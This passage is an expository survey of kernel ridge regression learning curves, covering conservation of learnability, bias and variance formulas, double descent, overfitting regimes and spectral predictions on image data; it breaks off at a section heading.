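For Θ on the circle, the threshold is 0.23. One noise-free example therefore raises the expected error for a two-cycle wave of unit power from 1 to 1.07, because the predictor fits the label mostly with slower waves.

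### Conservation of learnability

The derivation of these formulas starts from an exact result. With fixed training inputs and noiseless labels, the predictor is linear in the labels, so its coefficients are linear in the target's coefficients, v̂ = Tv for some matrix T. The diagonal entry Tᵢᵢ is the coefficient of φᵢ in the predictor when the target is φᵢ. This is the learnability of φᵢ for that training set, and Lᵢ is its average over training sets.

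Let Φ be the table of values φᵢ(xⱼ), with one row per eigenfunction and one column per training input, and let Λ be the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. Mercer's theorem gives K = ΦᵀΛΦ, and the kernel ridge formula becomes

T = ΛΦ(K + δI)⁻¹Φᵀ.

The trace of a product of matrices (the sum of its diagonal entries) does not change when the last factor moves to the front. If μ₁, …, μₙ are the eigenvalues of K, then

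Σᵢ Tᵢᵢ = trace of K(K + δI)⁻¹ = Σⱼ μⱼ/(μⱼ + δ).

Without a ridge, every term on the right is 1, so the learnabilities add up to n. With a ridge, they add up to less. Simon and colleagues call this result the conservation of learnability. It holds for every training set with an invertible kernel matrix, and for any complete orthonormal set of target functions, not just the eigenfunctions. They illustrated it on ten points of a circle, where the ten learnabilities added up to n exactly for kernel regression and approximately for wide trained networks.

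A kernel can therefore only divide learnability among its eigenfunctions, up to a fixed total. Raising one eigenvalue never lowers the learnability of its own eigenfunction or raises that of any other. According to the formulas, each new example increases an eigenfunction's learnability Lᵢ in proportion to Lᵢ(1 − Lᵢ), so eigenfunctions with learnability near 1/2 gain the most.

The learnabilities of orthonormal functions sum to at most n, the number of training examples, which also limits what a kernel can learn. Suppose the inputs are strings of d signs, with d odd, and the target is their parity, which is 1 if the number of plus signs is even and −1 if it is odd. For the NTK of a fully connected network, at least 2^(d−1) orthonormal functions have learnabilities no lower than the parity function's. The parity function's learnability is therefore at most n/2^(d−1), and Simon and colleagues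 conclude that the expected test error is at least (1 − n/2^(d−1))² when n is below 2^(d−1). With 21 signs and 100,000 examples, this lower bound is 0.82, compared with an error of 1 for always predicting zero.

### From the conservation law to the formulas

Simon and colleagues then approximate the entries of Φ as independent standard Gaussian variables. Changing the sign of one row of Φ leaves its distribution the same but reverses the sign of every off-diagonal entry in the corresponding row of T. These entries therefore average to zero, so the average predictor does not mix different eigenfunctions.

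For the diagonal entries, take δ = 0 and let pᵢ be the vector of values of φᵢ at the training inputs. Write K = K₋ᵢ + λᵢpᵢpᵢᵀ, where K₋ᵢ is the kernel matrix without the contribution of φᵢ. The standard formula for the inverse of such a sum gives

Tᵢᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + 1/sᵢ), with sᵢ = pᵢᵀK₋ᵢ⁻¹pᵢ.

The vector pᵢ is independent of K₋ᵢ, so for large n the random number sᵢ stays close to its average. That average hardly depends on i, because removing one of many eigenfunctions barely changes the kernel matrix. One can therefore replace every 1/sᵢ by the same constant κ. The conservation law determines κ by requiring the learnabilities λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) to add up to n. A ridge acts like a very large number of extra eigenfunctions whose tiny eigenvalues add up to δ. Together they contribute δ/κ to the sum of learnabilities, which is the last term in the equation for κ.

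Simon and colleagues obtain the variance by differentiating the average of T with respect to the eigenvalues. Cheng and Montanari (2024), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, describe an equivalent problem that makes the result easier to understand. In this problem, the predictor's coefficients are

v̂ᵢ = Lᵢ(vᵢ + ωgᵢ/√n),

where the gᵢ are independent standard Gaussians. It is as if one observed each target coefficient directly with some noise, and then shrank it by the factor Lᵢ. The noise level satisfies ω² = σ² + R, where R is the expected test error. The error enters its own formula because the parts of the target that the predictor gets wrong disturb the estimates of all the other coefficients, just as label noise does.

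Adding up the squared bias and the variance of every coefficient gives

R = B + (σ² + R)·Σᵢ Lᵢ²/n.

Solving for R gives the formula for the total error, R + σ² = E0(B + σ²). E0 is therefore the factor by which this feedback amplifies the missed part of the target and the label noise.

### Equal eigenvalues and the peak in sample size

The simplest example has M equal eigenvalues, with all others zero. Let M be large, let there be no ridge, and let the target have total power Σvᵢ² = 1 within the M eigenfunctions. For n < M, the budget is shared equally, so every learnability is n/M. Then E0 = 1/(1 − n/M), and

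B = (1 − n/M)²,

variance = (n/M)(1 − n/M) + σ²(n/M)/(1 − n/M).

For n > M, all M learnabilities are 1. As δ goes to zero, so does κ, and the term δ/κ takes up the remaining n − M units of the budget. The bias is then zero and the variance is σ²M/(n − M). With σ² = 0.1, the values are:

| n/M | Full bias | Variance | Fixed-input bias | Noise term | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
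| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

As the number of examples n grows, the error falls, diverges at n = M, and then falls again. This is double descent in the number of examples rather than in the width. It comes entirely from the variance, because the bias falls steadily to zero.

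Near n = M, the predictor must fit n noisy labels using barely more than n functions. The kernel matrix has eigenvalues close to zero, which magnify the label noise. When n exceeds M, the predictor cannot fit every label, so it averages the noise. In the formula, E0 diverges because n functions each have a learnability close to 1, so ΣLᵢ² approaches n. A kernel that spreads its total learnability over many partly learned functions avoids the divergence. For Θ on the circle with n = 10, ΣLᵢ² is 6.3 and E0 is 2.7.

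Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020) studied this example in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* and compared it with random-feature models. In the previous section's model, the random features produce a peak in the test error even without label noise. Here the features are fixed and can express the target exactly, so without noise the error falls linearly from 1 to 0 at n = M. The peak returns if part of the target lies outside the span of the M eigenfunctions, because B no longer goes to zero.

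A ridge removes the divergence. If each eigenvalue is 1/M, Canatar and colleagues find that δ = σ² minimises the error at every n. This agrees with the Gaussian process interpretation of kernel ridge regression, since the target's average power per eigenfunction is also 1/M. With σ² = δ = 0.1, the error at n = M is 0.27, of which 0.07 is bias and 0.20 is variance. A smaller ridge may still leave a finite peak. For δ ≥ 1, the error can increase with n only if σ² > 2δ + 1.

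### A possible peak for each degree

The equal-eigenvalue example also describes the NTK on high-dimensional spheres, where the eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics and all harmonics of the same degree share an eigenvalue. In d dimensions, there are about d^ℓ/ℓ! harmonics of degree ℓ. Canatar and colleagues show that when n is comparable to this number, the predictor has already learned the lower degrees and has learned almost nothing of the higher ones. The harmonics of degree ℓ then follow the equal-eigenvalue formulas, except that the eigenvalues of all higher degrees add up to an extra ridge and the target's higher-degree components count as label noise. The test error can therefore have one peak per degree, near n = d, n = d²/2 and so on.

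Whether a peak appears depends on the size of the extra ridge. For the kernel Θ in high dimensions, the eigenvalues of degree ℓ sum to the coefficient of u^ℓ in the Taylor series of Θ(u). These coefficients are 1/π for degree 0, 1 for degree 1 and 3/(2π) for degree 2, and over all degrees they sum to Θ(1) = 2. While the predictor is learning the linear part of the target, the extra ridge is the sum of the coefficients above degree 1, which is 2 − 1/π − 1 = 0.68. By Canatar and colleagues' criterion, the error for a linear target then rises with n only if σ² exceeds about 2.3 times the target's power. For a linear target of unit power and σ² = 0.1, the error at n = d is 0.41, even without an explicit ridge. Canatar and colleagues also found that deeper ReLU networks have a larger extra ridge at low degrees, because their eigenvalues fall more slowly.

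Real inputs vary more in some directions than in others, which changes this pattern. In *Learning between the peaks*, Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026) apply the formulas to polynomial kernels and Gaussian inputs whose variance in the j-th direction is proportional to j^(−α). For α between 0 and 1, the predictor's variance still peaks when n is on the order of d, d² and so on, but the peaks shrink as α grows. If the target depends mainly on the high-variance directions, the bias can drop earlier, because the target's degree-m component becomes learnable with about d^(m(1−α)) examples instead of d^m. With α = 0.5, a quadratic component needs on the order of d examples instead of d². For α > 1, the variance of the ridgeless predictor levels off at a constant.

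### The history of the formulas

Physicists and statisticians derived these formulas several times, largely unaware of each other's work. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* lists Krogh and Hertz's 1992 work on linear regression among the early results. According to Simon and colleagues, the kernel version grew out of studies of Gaussian process regression by Opper in 1997 and Sollich in 1999. Sollich published an estimate of the total error for a given target in 2001. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan connected it to the NTK in 2020 using the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics for averaging over random systems. That year, Jacot and colleagues derived a version with random matrix theory. Statisticians had found equivalent formulas for linear ridge regression.

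### Gaussian features and the proofs

All the kernel derivations treat the eigenfunctions as independent Gaussian features in some form. This is not literally true, because the eigenfunctions are uncorrelated but far from independent. On the circle, for example, the squares of √2·cos θ and √2·sin θ always add up to 2, and cos θ determines cos 2θ. The hope is that only the correlations affect the test error when there are many examples and many eigenfunctions.

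Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) point out in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* that Gaussian inputs do not make the assumption true. For example, if the input z is Gaussian, a typical eigenfunction is close to (z² − 1)/√2, which is not Gaussian.

Cheng and Montanari proved the formulas under weaker conditions. The features can be independent with light tails, or dependent if they satisfy a strong concentration condition. There can be infinitely many features, and the results include the ridgeless case. The formulas describe individual large training sets as well as the average over them. With high probability, the fixed-input bias of a single training set is within a factor 1 + O(1/√n) of E0·B, and its noise term is within a factor 1 + O(1/n) of (E0 − 1)σ², up to logarithms.

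The proof has two restrictions that matter for the NTK. Its condition on the features excludes most nonlinear kernels on the sphere. It also requires a very smooth target, with Σvᵢ²/λᵢ² finite, whereas a function needs only a finite Σvᵢ²/λᵢ to belong to the kernel's function space. Cheng and Montanari suspect that the smoothness condition is an artefact of their method.

Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, removed both restrictions. Their proof covers any target with finite average square. It divides the eigenfunctions into a leading group and a remainder. The values of the leading eigenfunctions must not have very heavy tails, and the remainder's joint contribution to the kernel matrix must be close to a fixed diagonal matrix. They verified these conditions for kernels on the sphere that depend only on the angle between two points, a class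 that includes the NTK of a fully connected network.

In low dimensions, the formulas can be wrong by a constant factor. One example is the circle kernel with eigenvalue 1 for the constant function and 1/m² for waves with m cycles. The squared norm of a function is the square of its mean plus its average squared slope, so with many training points the ridgeless predictor runs almost straight from each label to the next. At a fraction t of the way between two points, the noise term is σ²((1 − t)² + t²), which averages to 2σ²/3. The formulas give σ², because E0 approaches 2. For a slow wave, they give a fixed-input bias that is an eighth of the true value. Both results have the right dependence on n, but the formulas assume Gaussian features, which do not reproduce the effect of the wide gaps that randomly placed points leave on the circle. Simon and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Tomasini,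 Sclocchi and Wyart, which found that the Gaussian assumption does not quite hold in some noisy low-dimensional problems.

### Measured bias and variance on images

No one has proved that the conditions hold for photographs or handwritten digits, so the evidence comes from experiments. Canatar and colleagues measured bias and variance separately on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They added label noise with σ² = 0.5 to targets of total power 1 and used a ridge of 0.01. At each training set size n, they fitted the predictor to 150 random training sets and computed the mean and variance of its predictions. On both data sets, the bias fell steadily as n grew, and the variance alone produced a peak in the total error. The theoretical curves closely followed the measured bias, variance and total error.

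The kernel in this test was a Gaussian function of the distance between two images, not an NTK. The direct evidence for NTKs on images concerns the total error. Canatar and colleagues found that the formulas closely matched the measured error when a two-layer NTK was used to distinguish pairs of MNIST digits. Misiakiewicz and Saeed used the NTK of a ReLU network of depth five, without a ridge, to predict the digit in an MNIST image as a number from 0 to 9. With 2 to 20,000 training images, the formulas matched the average error over 50 random training sets.

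For these comparisons, the researchers computed the eigenvalues and target coefficients from a labelled sample much larger than the training set. In Canatar and colleagues' experiments, this sample was the whole data set, including the test images. The comparisons therefore show that the formulas give the right error when supplied with the right eigenvalues, but not that anyone could have known those eigenvalues beforehand. Some other estimators of the test error need only the training data.

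Karkada and colleagues predicted test errors on CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet from the covariance matrix of the images and a polynomial decomposition of the target, without computing a kernel matrix. They approximated the kernel's eigenfunctions by polynomials in the principal components of the images, the directions along which the images vary most. Each eigenvalue is then a product of the variances along those directions, multiplied by a constant that depends on the kernel and the polynomial's degree.

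## When bias and variance are both small

The expected test error of kernel ridge regression is E0·B + (E0 − 1)σ², where B is the full bias and E0 is the overfitting coefficient. For this error to be small, both B and the variance, (E0 − 1)(B + σ²), must be small. B is small when the target's power lies in eigenfunctions that the predictor learns. The variance is small when E0, which does not depend on the target, is close to 1.

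### Where the target's power lies

The full bias includes a fraction (κ/(λ + κ))² of the power in an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ, where κ is the effective ridge. This fraction is 1% if λ is nine times κ, 25% if λ equals κ, and 81% if λ is a ninth of κ. The bias is therefore small when nearly all the power lies in eigenfunctions with eigenvalues well above κ. Since κ falls as n grows, the predictor learns eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues from fewer examples than those with small eigenvalues, a tendency known as *spectral bias*.

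Canatar and colleagues measure how well a target suits a kernel by its *cumulative power* C(j), the fraction of the target's power in the j eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues. For the same kernel, input distribution and relative noise level, if one target has a higher C(j) than another at every j, its error as a fraction of its total power is lower at every n. This is because the unlearned fraction grows as the eigenvalue falls, so moving power from one eigenfunction to another with a larger eigenvalue always lowers B and leaves E0 unchanged.

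For the two-layer ReLU kernel on the circle, with ten examples and no ridge, the learnability is 0.983 for waves with one cycle and 0.663 for waves with four. A target with 90% of its power in one-cycle waves and 10% in four-cycle waves has a full bias of 0.012. Swapping the two shares raises the bias to 0.102. The coefficient E0 is 2.7 in both cases, so label noise with σ² = 0.1 adds 0.17 to the error for either target. The first target meets the condition on the bias, but most of its error is variance.

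Canatar and colleagues applied the idea to MNIST digits, using the NTK of a two-layer network. The test error fell faster with n for telling 0s from 1s than for telling 8s from 9s. The kernel's eigenvalues on the two sets of images were too similar to explain the difference, but the cumulative power rose faster for 0s against 1s. Canatar and colleagues also compared MNIST with CIFAR-10 under a Gaussian kernel, and again found similar eigenvalues but very different cumulative power. The ordering result covers two targets on the same inputs, and here the inputs differ too, so cumulative power is a heuristic explanation.

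### Spreading learnability thinly

Without a ridge, the learnabilities Lᵢ sum to n. The overfitting coefficient E0 = n/(n − ΣLᵢ²) is close to 1 only if the sum of their squares is much smaller than n, so most of the total must come from small learnabilities. But for the bias to be small, the eigenfunctions that make up the target must have learnabilities close to 1. Both conditions can hold if the target consists of a few eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues and very many others have small, similar eigenvalues.

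For example, let ten eigenfunctions have eigenvalue 1 and 100,000 others have eigenvalue 1/100,000, and let n = 1,000. Then κ is 0.001. The first ten each have learnability 0.999, and the others 0.0099. E0 is 1.02, so only 2% of the noise variance σ² enters the test error, even though the predictor fits every noisy label exactly. A target made of the first ten eigenfunctions has a bias of one millionth of its power. The predictor spreads the label noise over 100,000 directions, so the noise has little effect at any new input.

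Zhou, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression*, turn this into a bound that holds for any eigenvalues. For a cut-off k, define the effective number of eigenfunctions beyond it as

R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)²/Σ_{i>k} λᵢ².

If k < n < R_k, then

E0 ≤ (1 − k/n)⁻²(1 − n/R_k)⁻¹.

With k = 10, the bound in the example is 1.03. A kernel passes the test if, for some k, k is much smaller than n and R_k is much larger than n.

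E0 also limits how much choosing the best ridge can reduce the error. When the error is measured against noisy test labels, it equals E0(B + σ²), and the ridgeless error is at most E0 times the error at the best ridge, with E0 computed at δ = 0. This follows because E0 is never below 1, so the error at the best ridge is at least B + σ² at that ridge, and because B is lowest at δ = 0, since removing the ridge raises every learnability. The bound is exact when the target is zero and the best ridge is therefore infinite. It does not hold for the error against the noise-free target, where the best ridge can bring the error close to zero while the ridgeless error stays positive.

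### Eigenvalues that fall as a power law

The eigenvalues of most kernels used in practice fall steadily, without a sharp gap between large and small. Suppose λᵢ = i^(−a) with a > 1, and let there be no ridge. For large n, κ is small and sums over i become integrals. Substituting u = κ^(1/a)·i gives

ΣLᵢ = Σ 1/(1 + κi^a) ≈ κ^(−1/a)·J₁, with J₁ = ∫ du/(1 + u^a),

ΣLᵢ² ≈ κ^(−1/a)·J₂, with J₂ = ∫ du/(1 + u^a)²,

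where both integrals run from 0 to infinity. Integrating J₁ by parts gives

J₁ = a∫ u^a/(1 + u^a)² du = a(J₁ − J₂),

since u^a is (1 + u^a) − 1. Hence J₂ = (1 − 1/a)J₁. The learnabilities sum to n, so their squares sum to n(1 − 1/a), and

E0 → a.

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, found this limit by a longer calculation. They checked it on artificial Gaussian features with exact power-law eigenvalues, and the measured errors were close to the prediction for a range of powers at n = 1,024. Their test error includes the noise in the test labels, so its limit is aσ². The limit is (a − 1)σ² when the error is measured against the noise-free target, provided the bias goes to zero.

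For the ReLU NTK on a d-dimensional sphere, the eigenvalues at degree k fall as 1/k^(d+1), and there are about kᵈ harmonics up to degree k, so the i-th eigenvalue falls as i^(−(d+1)/d) and a = (d + 1)/d. The limit of E0 is 2 for d = 1 and 1.1 for d = 10, and the noise adds σ²/d to the error. By comparison, copying the label of the nearest training input leaves an error of σ² in every dimension.

On the circle, the formulas give E0 = 2.7 for the two-layer kernel at n = 10 and 2.04 at n = 100, so their values are close to the limit of 2 even for small training sets. However, the formulas can overstate the noise term in one dimension.

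The limit also holds only if the kernel can express the target. If part of the target, with power p, lies in eigenfunctions with eigenvalue zero, the error tends to ap + (a − 1)σ². This applies to the two-layer ReLU network without bias terms, whose kernel cannot represent harmonics of odd degree above 1.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar and colleagues classify learning methods by what happens to the expected error as n grows without limit, when the labels contain noise. Measured against the noise-free target, the error of a *benign* method goes to zero, that of a *tempered* method settles at a positive constant, and that of a *catastrophic* method grows without bound. For kernel regression with a fixed kernel, the kind depends on how fast the eigenvalues fall:

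| Eigenvalues | Ridge | Limit of E0 | Kind | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i⁻¹(log i)^(−c), c > 1 | none | 1 | Benign | No standard kernel |
| i^(−a), a > 1 | none | a | Tempered | ReLU NTK, Laplace kernel |
| i^(−log i) or faster | none | Infinite | Catastrophic | Gaussian kernel |
| Any of these | fixed, δ > 0 | 1 | Benign | |

The Laplace kernel is e^(−‖x − x′‖/s) and the Gaussian kernel is e^(−‖x − x′‖²/s²), where s sets the width. They differ only by the square in the exponent, which makes the Gaussian kernel smooth where its two inputs coincide and makes its eigenvalues fall much faster than the Laplace kernel's.

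Mallinar and colleagues left the cases between the rows of the table open, and Zhou and colleagues settled them with the ratio k/r_k, where r_k is the sum of all the eigenvalues after the k-th, divided by the largest of them. Overfitting is benign if k/r_k goes to zero as k grows, tempered if it tends to a positive constant, and catastrophic if it goes to infinity. For the power law, k/r_k tends to a − 1. For λᵢ = e^(−i), r_k is 1.58 at every k, so k/r_k grows without limit. The proof concerns the formulas for E0, so it relies on their assumption of Gaussian features.

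Mallinar and colleagues reproduced three of the cases by fitting pure noise. They drew inputs from a sphere, gave them random labels with mean zero and variance 1, and measured how far the predictions were from zero. With a ridge of 0.1, the Gaussian kernel's error fell towards zero as n grew. Without a ridge, the Laplace kernel's error levelled off and the Gaussian kernel's error diverged.

In higher dimensions, the Gaussian kernel's test error started to diverge at larger n. This may be because the kernel's eigenvalues on a d-dimensional domain fall roughly as e^(−i^(2/d)). Near the i-th eigenvalue, this decay resembles a power law with exponent (2/d)i^(2/d), which at i = 1,000 is 67 for d = 3 but only 0.8 for d = 10. A kernel that is catastrophic in the limit of infinite n can therefore be harmless at all practical training set sizes.

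According to Mallinar and colleagues, overfitting in wide networks can be catastrophic rather than tempered, because a suitable activation function can make the NTK almost any kernel on the sphere, including the Gaussian kernel. They knew of no standard kernel in a fixed dimension whose eigenvalues fall slowly enough for ridgeless regression to be benign.

A ridge lowers E0 because it contributes δ/κ to the sum that equals n in the equation for κ, but adds nothing to ΣLᵢ². With power-law eigenvalues and fixed δ, the ridge term eventually dominates that sum, κ approaches δ/n, and E0 − 1 falls as n^(1/a − 1). For a = 2 and δ = 0.1, E0 is 1.23 at n = 100 and 1.08 at n = 1,000, instead of about 2 without a ridge. The bias also vanishes, because κ goes to zero. If δ instead grows in proportion to n, as it does in papers that average the training errors and keep the penalty fixed, some bias remains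 at every n, because κ cannot fall below δ/n, which is then constant.

Early stopping acts approximately like a ridge, so it should also make overfitting benign. Mallinar and colleagues trained a ReLU network with hidden layers of 500 units on labels with mean 1 and variance 1. Early in training, its predictions were close to the correct constant. Once the training error fell below the noise variance, the test error rose and settled at a level that did not fall to zero with more data. Similarly, residual networks trained on house-number images with some labels flipped approached zero test error as n grew when they were stopped early, but not when they were trained until they fitted every label.

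These networks had finite width, and the classifiers match the kernel theory only qualitatively. Their test error was roughly equal to the fraction of flipped labels, whereas the theory for squared error predicts a much smaller proportion in high dimension.

### Polynomials on a high-dimensional sphere

The limit E0 → 1 + 1/d holds for fixed d and very large n. With many input dimensions, realistic training sets are far from this limit, and bias and variance change in stages.

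Suppose the inputs are *isotropic*, with no special direction, because they are uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions. There are about dᵏ/k! independent spherical harmonics of degree k. In 100 dimensions, there are 100 of degree 1, 5,049 of degree 2 and 171,600 of degree 3. If a kernel depends only on the angle between inputs, rotational symmetry gives all harmonics of the same degree the same average learnability. Their learnabilities sum to at most n, so each is at most about n·k!/dᵏ. Such a kernel therefore needs on the order of dᵏ examples to learn a degree-k polynomial, whatever its eigenvalues.

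This many examples is also enough if the kernel gives degree k a nonzero weight. Let s_k be the sum of the eigenvalues of degree k, which hardly depends on d. Each of these eigenvalues is about s_k·k!/dᵏ. If n is much larger than the number of harmonics up to degree k but much smaller than the number of degree k + 1, nearly all of the total n comes from the higher degrees, and κ is about (s_{k+1} + s_{k+2} + …)/n. The eigenvalues of degree k are then far above κ, and those of degree k + 1 are far below it.

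For the two-layer ReLU kernel in 100 dimensions, the formulas give approximately:

| Examples n | Learnability, degree 1 | Learnability, degree 2 | E0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 1.27 |
| 700 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 1.20 |
| 5,049 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 1.41 |
| 200,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.03 |

E0 peaks when the number of examples is close to the number of harmonics of one degree, because many learnabilities are then intermediate. Between the peaks, E0 approaches 1 as d grows. Zhou and colleagues obtain this from their bound by setting the cut-off k to the number of harmonics already learned. Then k is much smaller than n, while R_k is much larger than n because it is at least of the order of the number of harmonics of the next degree. In 100 dimensions, the dip between degrees 1 and 2 is still shallow, and even with 5,049 examples E0 is far above its eventual limit of about 1.01.

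A peak in E0 does not always produce a peak in the error, because the bias is falling at the same time. With the two-layer ReLU kernel, the error peaks only if σ² exceeds about 1.7 times the target's power for a purely quadratic target, or 2.3 times for a linear one. With less noise, the kernel learns in stages without a visible peak in the error.

Xiao, Hu and colleagues proved the formulas for each stage in *Precise Learning Curves and Higher-Order Scaling Limits for Dot Product Kernel Regression*. Their proof assumes random target coefficients at the degree being learned and above. It confirms that the higher degrees act both as a ridge and as label noise. They count the variance from drawing the training inputs as bias at the degree being learned, so their bias is larger than the full bias, but the total error is the same.

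In simulations with a convolutional kernel, the error fell steadily as n grew when the ratio between the eigenvalues of successive degrees was small. When the ratio was large, the error had several peaks, because the higher degrees provided too little ridge regularization to suppress them.

The convolutional kernel compares inputs patch by patch, which reduces the number of examples needed. With p patches of d₀ coordinates each, it has about p·d₀ᵏ/k! eigenfunctions of degree k, compared with (p·d₀)ᵏ/k! for a fully connected network. For the values used in the simulations, p = 6 and d₀ = 14, learning a quadratic target takes on the order of 600 examples instead of 3,600 if the target is a sum of functions of single patches. A product of coordinates from two different patches has eigenvalue zero under this kernel, so it remains in the bias however many examples are used.

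### Uneven data directions

In natural data, some directions vary much more than others, so eigenfunctions of the same degree can have different eigenvalues. Rizzi and colleagues modeled this in August 2026 by making the variance in the j-th direction proportional to j^(−α). In their model, the differences in eigenvalues allow a kernel to learn some targets from fewer examples. They proved that when the total variance is 1, α < 1 and d is large, each kernel eigenvalue is the product of the variances of the directions involved and a constant that depends on the degree.

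The largest input variance is 1/r, where r = Σj^(−α) is close to d^(1−α)/(1 − α). A degree-m polynomial in the leading directions therefore has an eigenvalue of order 1/rᵐ, while one in the last directions has an eigenvalue of order 1/dᵐ. With d = 10,000 and α = 0.5, r is about 200. Learning a quadratic function of the leading directions then takes on the order of 40,000 examples, compared with 100 million for isotropic inputs.

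Only a few polynomials of a given degree use the leading directions, so learning them adds little variance. Most of the others reach the threshold κ when n is of order dᵐ, as before, and the variance peaks there. If the target lies in the leading directions, the bias drops at a much smaller n, and the extra examples near the variance peak bring no corresponding reduction in bias.

Whether the bias drops early depends on the target. Rizzi and colleagues consider targets in which the coefficient of a polynomial in directions i₁, …, i_m is proportional to (i₁·…·i_m)^(−ω). If ω is above 1/2, the early directions hold most of the power and the bias drops early. If ω is below 1/2, the last directions matter too, and learning the degree-m part still takes on the order of dᵐ examples. When the target depends on a single projection of the input, the kernel learns it early if the projection is along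 the leading direction. If the projection is along a random direction, ω is α/2, which is below 1/2 for every α < 1, so uneven variances do not reduce the order of the number of examples. These single-projection results rest on a conjecture, supported by simulations, that the target's power is distributed over the true eigenfunctions as it is over Hermite polynomials.

For α > 1, the variance of the inputs is concentrated in a few directions even when d is very large. The kernel's eigenvalues then fall as a power law with exponent α, up to logarithms. Overfitting is tempered, and the ridgeless variance is proportional to (α − 1)σ². A fixed ridge makes the variance fall roughly as n^(1/α − 1), the rate derived above for power-law eigenvalues. But if ω is below 1/2, the ridge also raises the number of examples needed for degree m from just above dᵐ to about d^(mα).

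### Predicting learning curves from the covariance

Karkada and colleagues applied a similar description of the eigenvalues to real images in October 2025. Their method has four steps.

1. Compute the covariance matrix of the inputs and the variances γ₁, γ₂, … along its principal components.
2. Expand the kernel in powers of xᵀx′ for inputs of typical length, which gives a coefficient c_ℓ for each degree ℓ. The predicted eigenfunctions are Hermite polynomials in the principal components, which are orthonormal for Gaussian inputs, and each eigenvalue is c_ℓ multiplied by one factor γⱼ for each time the j-th component appears.
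3. Estimate the target's coefficient on each polynomial from labelled examples.
4. Insert the eigenvalues and coefficients into the formulas for κ, B and E0.

A kernel can learn a quadratic function before it has learned every linear one. In one example, a Gaussian kernel's coefficient c_ℓ falls by a factor of 4 with each additional degree, and the data have two components with variances 0.5 and 0.05. Relative to the constant function, the eigenvalues are 0.125 for the linear function of the first component, 0.0156 for its quadratic function, and 0.0125 for the linear function of the second component. The predictor therefore learns the quadratic function of the strong component slightly earlier than the linear function of the weak one.

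The third step needed the most care. If the inputs are not exactly Gaussian, the Hermite polynomials overlap, and estimating each coefficient separately counts some of the target's power more than once. To avoid this, Karkada and colleagues evaluated 30,000 polynomials on 80,000 examples and orthogonalized them one at a time, starting with the lowest degrees. This has to be done only once per target, and the same coefficients work for any kernel of this type.

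The test data were SVHN, CIFAR-5m (more than 5 million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10) and ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The tasks with real labels included separating vehicles from animals and even from odd digits. The predicted curves of test error against n closely followed the measured ones. For artificial polynomial targets, the method also predicted the number of examples needed to reduce the error to half the target's power, including both the growth rate and the constant factor. Treating the inputs as isotropic gave clearly wrong curves. Predictions from the numerical eigenvectors of a 25,000 by 25,000 kernel matrix got worse as n approached the size of that matrix.

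The approximation fails when the kernel is too narrow for the spread of the data, because the higher-degree terms are then no longer small corrections to the lower-degree ones. It also fails when the data are far from Gaussian. The predicted eigenvalues were less accurate for MNIST than for CIFAR-10 or SVHN, and were only roughly right for a table of mushroom characteristics.

The ReLU NTK and the Laplace kernel are not smooth where two inputs coincide, so their expansion in powers of xᵀx′ works only if all inputs have nearly the same length. This requires many directions of comparable variance. As a rule of thumb, the effective dimension (Σγⱼ)²/Σγⱼ² should be at least 20, but for unprocessed CIFAR-5m images it is about 9. Karkada and colleagues therefore partly equalised the variances of the components and rescaled every image to the same length before using these kernels. They also used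 artificial targets to test the ReLU NTK's learning curves, so the evidence from real labels comes from the Gaussian and Laplace kernels.

### Parity

Simon and colleagues' bound in the previous section implies that the NTK of a fully connected network needs exponentially many examples to learn the parity, or product, of a whole string of signs. Learning the parity of only a few chosen signs can also take many examples.

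Let the inputs be strings of d random signs, and let the kernel depend only on the inner product of two strings, as the NTK of a fully connected network does. Zhou and colleagues note that the eigenfunctions are then the parities of all the possible subsets of positions. A kernel of this kind treats all positions alike, so all subsets of the same size k have the same average learnability. Since the learnabilities sum to at most n, each is at most n divided by the number of subsets of size k. For 30 signs and 10,000 examples, this gives:

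| Signs in the parity | Subsets of this size | Highest possible learnability | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 435 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4,060 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 27,405 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 142,506 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 30,045,015 | 0.0003 | 0.999 |

Always predicting zero gives an error of 1. The limits follow from symmetry and the conservation of learnability alone, so they hold without Gaussian features and for any depth, activation function or ridge. A particular kernel can do worse. For example, the two-layer ReLU kernel without bias terms has eigenvalue zero for the parity of any odd number of signs greater than one, so it never learns the parity of three signs, regardless of the number of examples.

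The difficulty comes entirely from bias. The labels contain no noise, and the examples carry enough information to identify the rule. Writing the signs as zeros and ones turns the problem into a set of linear equations modulo 2, and slightly more than 30 examples usually determine which of the 30 positions matter. A kernel that compared only the five relevant positions would need at most 32 examples, one for each combination of their signs, but choosing that kernel requires knowing the positions in advance. Networks whose kernel changes during training can sometimes find the relevant positions from the data.

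## Estimating the test error from the training data alone

The eigenvalue formulas require the kernel's eigenvalues under the input distribution and the target's coefficients on the eigenfunctions, but a researcher usually has only n training examples. The researcher can still estimate the total test error from these examples, because the training error is approximately proportional to it and the constant can be computed from the kernel matrix. Since the training labels contain noise, this estimates the error against fresh noisy labels, E0(B + σ²).

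### From training error to test error

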